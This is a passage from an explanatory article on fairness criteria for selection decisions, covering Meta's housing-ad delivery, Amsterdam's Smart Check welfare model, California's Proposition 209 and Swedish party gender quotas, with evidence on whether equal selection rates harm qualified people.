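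The losses seem to come from Meta's method rather than from equalising audiences itself. Imana and colleagues also split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did for the same money.

The pairs provide a fairly strong comparison because the researchers drew the audiences at random and changed only the label. However, the two advertisements in a pair went to different people, and other advertisers may have bid differently to reach them. The housing label might also affect delivery in other ways. The study can't show harm to qualified people, because it counted who saw an advertisement, not who could afford the home, applied for it or moved in.

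### Amsterdam's welfare checks

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, it used 15 pieces of data, and an employee checked the cases it flagged. Selection is a burden here because investigators can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home. A "qualified" applicant here is someone whose application is in order and who should not be investigated.

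The city considered demographic parity but did not choose it. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model, the city wanted wrongly flagged people to make up the same share of each group. The table shows how the original model performed on several criteria.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group (demographic parity) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
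| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who should have been left alone | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The third row matters most to an applicant who has done nothing wrong, and it corresponds to equal opportunity when being left alone is the favourable decision. The city's measure shows a much smaller gap because a higher share of the non-Dutch applicants in these data (60%, against 47%) were labelled as needing investigation. Given those labels, equalising the city's measure would still leave a blameless non-Dutch applicant about 30% more likely to be flagged than a blameless Dutch one. The labels were doubtful because they came from caseworkers' past judgements, which the city admitted were open to interpretation.

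The city tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. By its chosen measure, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data by nationality and label, much as the Eindhoven group had. Afterwards, almost the same share of Western and non-Western nationals was wrongly flagged, but full-time parents fared worse relative to everyone else than before.

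From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications. The bias had reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations but was not noticeably better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. In November the city announced it would shelve the project.

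The correction may not have caused the reversal. The pilot had different applicants, and the city had nothing to compare it with because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low, since more than half of the training cases needed investigation but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of real applicants. A low cut-off would explain the extra investigations more easily than the reversed bias. Still, the case shows that a correction that works on one set of applicants may not work on the next.

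### Racial preferences at California's universities

None of these four organisations measured whether equal selection rates harmed qualified members of the disadvantaged group. Amsterdam did count its mistakes against blameless people in each group, but it was applying a different criterion. Research on affirmative action and quotas gives some indirect evidence, because it follows people for years to test whether such policies hurt those they are meant to help. But these policies are not classifiers trained to satisfy demographic parity, and a university that gives some applicants an advantage may still admit groups at very different rates.

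The best-known claim of harm is the mismatch hypothesis, that preferences place some students at universities they are poorly prepared for, so they would do better somewhere less selective. Proposition 209 made it possible to test this in California, where it ended racial preferences at public universities in 1998. If the hypothesis is right, students from under-represented minorities should have benefited from the ban.

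Bleemer (2021) found the opposite in *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*. Bleemer followed everyone who applied to the University of California from 1994 to 2002, wherever they studied, and compared how minority applicants' results changed after the ban with how other applicants' results changed, so that trends affecting everyone would cancel out.

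The ban harmed qualified members of the groups the preference had favoured. Minority applicants moved to less selective universities, and fewer of them earned degrees, both overall and in science and engineering. Their average wages in their 20s and 30s also fell, mainly among Hispanic applicants. Degree attainment fell most among the less academically qualified, the group that mismatch should have hurt most. The ban also discouraged thousands of qualified minority students from applying.

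This comparison is stronger than a before-and-after one, but it assumes that the two sets of applicants would have followed parallel trends without the ban. The ban also freed places for other applicants. If those applicants benefited, part of the measured difference would be their gain rather than the minority applicants' loss.

*Affirmative action and university fit* gives some support to the mismatch hypothesis. It found that minority students' graduation rates at the University of California rose by 4.35 percentage points after the ban on affirmative action. Some campuses were better at graduating well-prepared students and others at graduating less-prepared ones, and the match mattered most for students with the weakest qualifications. Better matching explained 18% of the increase, or about 0.8 points.

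The two findings can both be true, because a graduation rate covers only students who enrolled. Suppose that 1,000 minority students apply to a university system. Before a ban, 500 enrol and 60% of them graduate, while 40% of the others graduate elsewhere, for a total of 500 graduates. After the ban, only 350 enrol and 64% of them graduate. If the rate elsewhere is still 40%, the total falls to 484, even though the university's graduation rate has risen. Bleemer's results are more informative about whether preferences harmed the people they were meant to help, because they include applicants who were turned away. The evidence on matching still suggests that a preference could harm some students with weak preparation, even if it helps the group on average.

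### Party quotas in Sweden

In 1993 Sweden's Social Democrats required their local parties to alternate men and women on the ballot. *Gender Quotas and the Crisis of the Mediocre Man* (Besley, Folke and colleagues, 2017) examines whether this quota lowered the competence of politicians, which it measures by comparing each politician's earnings with those of people similar in characteristics such as age and education. It then compares places where the quota greatly increased women's share of seats with places where women were already well represented.

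Where the quota increased women's share the most, the competence of male politicians rose and that of women changed little. Besley and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the departure of mediocre male leaders, who had an interest in keeping stronger candidates off the list. A quota can therefore improve selection if those choosing candidates had been passing over good ones for their own reasons. If local parties had carelessly filled the women's places with weaker candidates, the quota would have made selection worse.

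An equal split of ballot places is demographic parity only if equal numbers of men and women seek them. Earning power is also an imperfect measure of how well someone governs. The study measures only the people parties selected, so it omits the qualified women they still left out.
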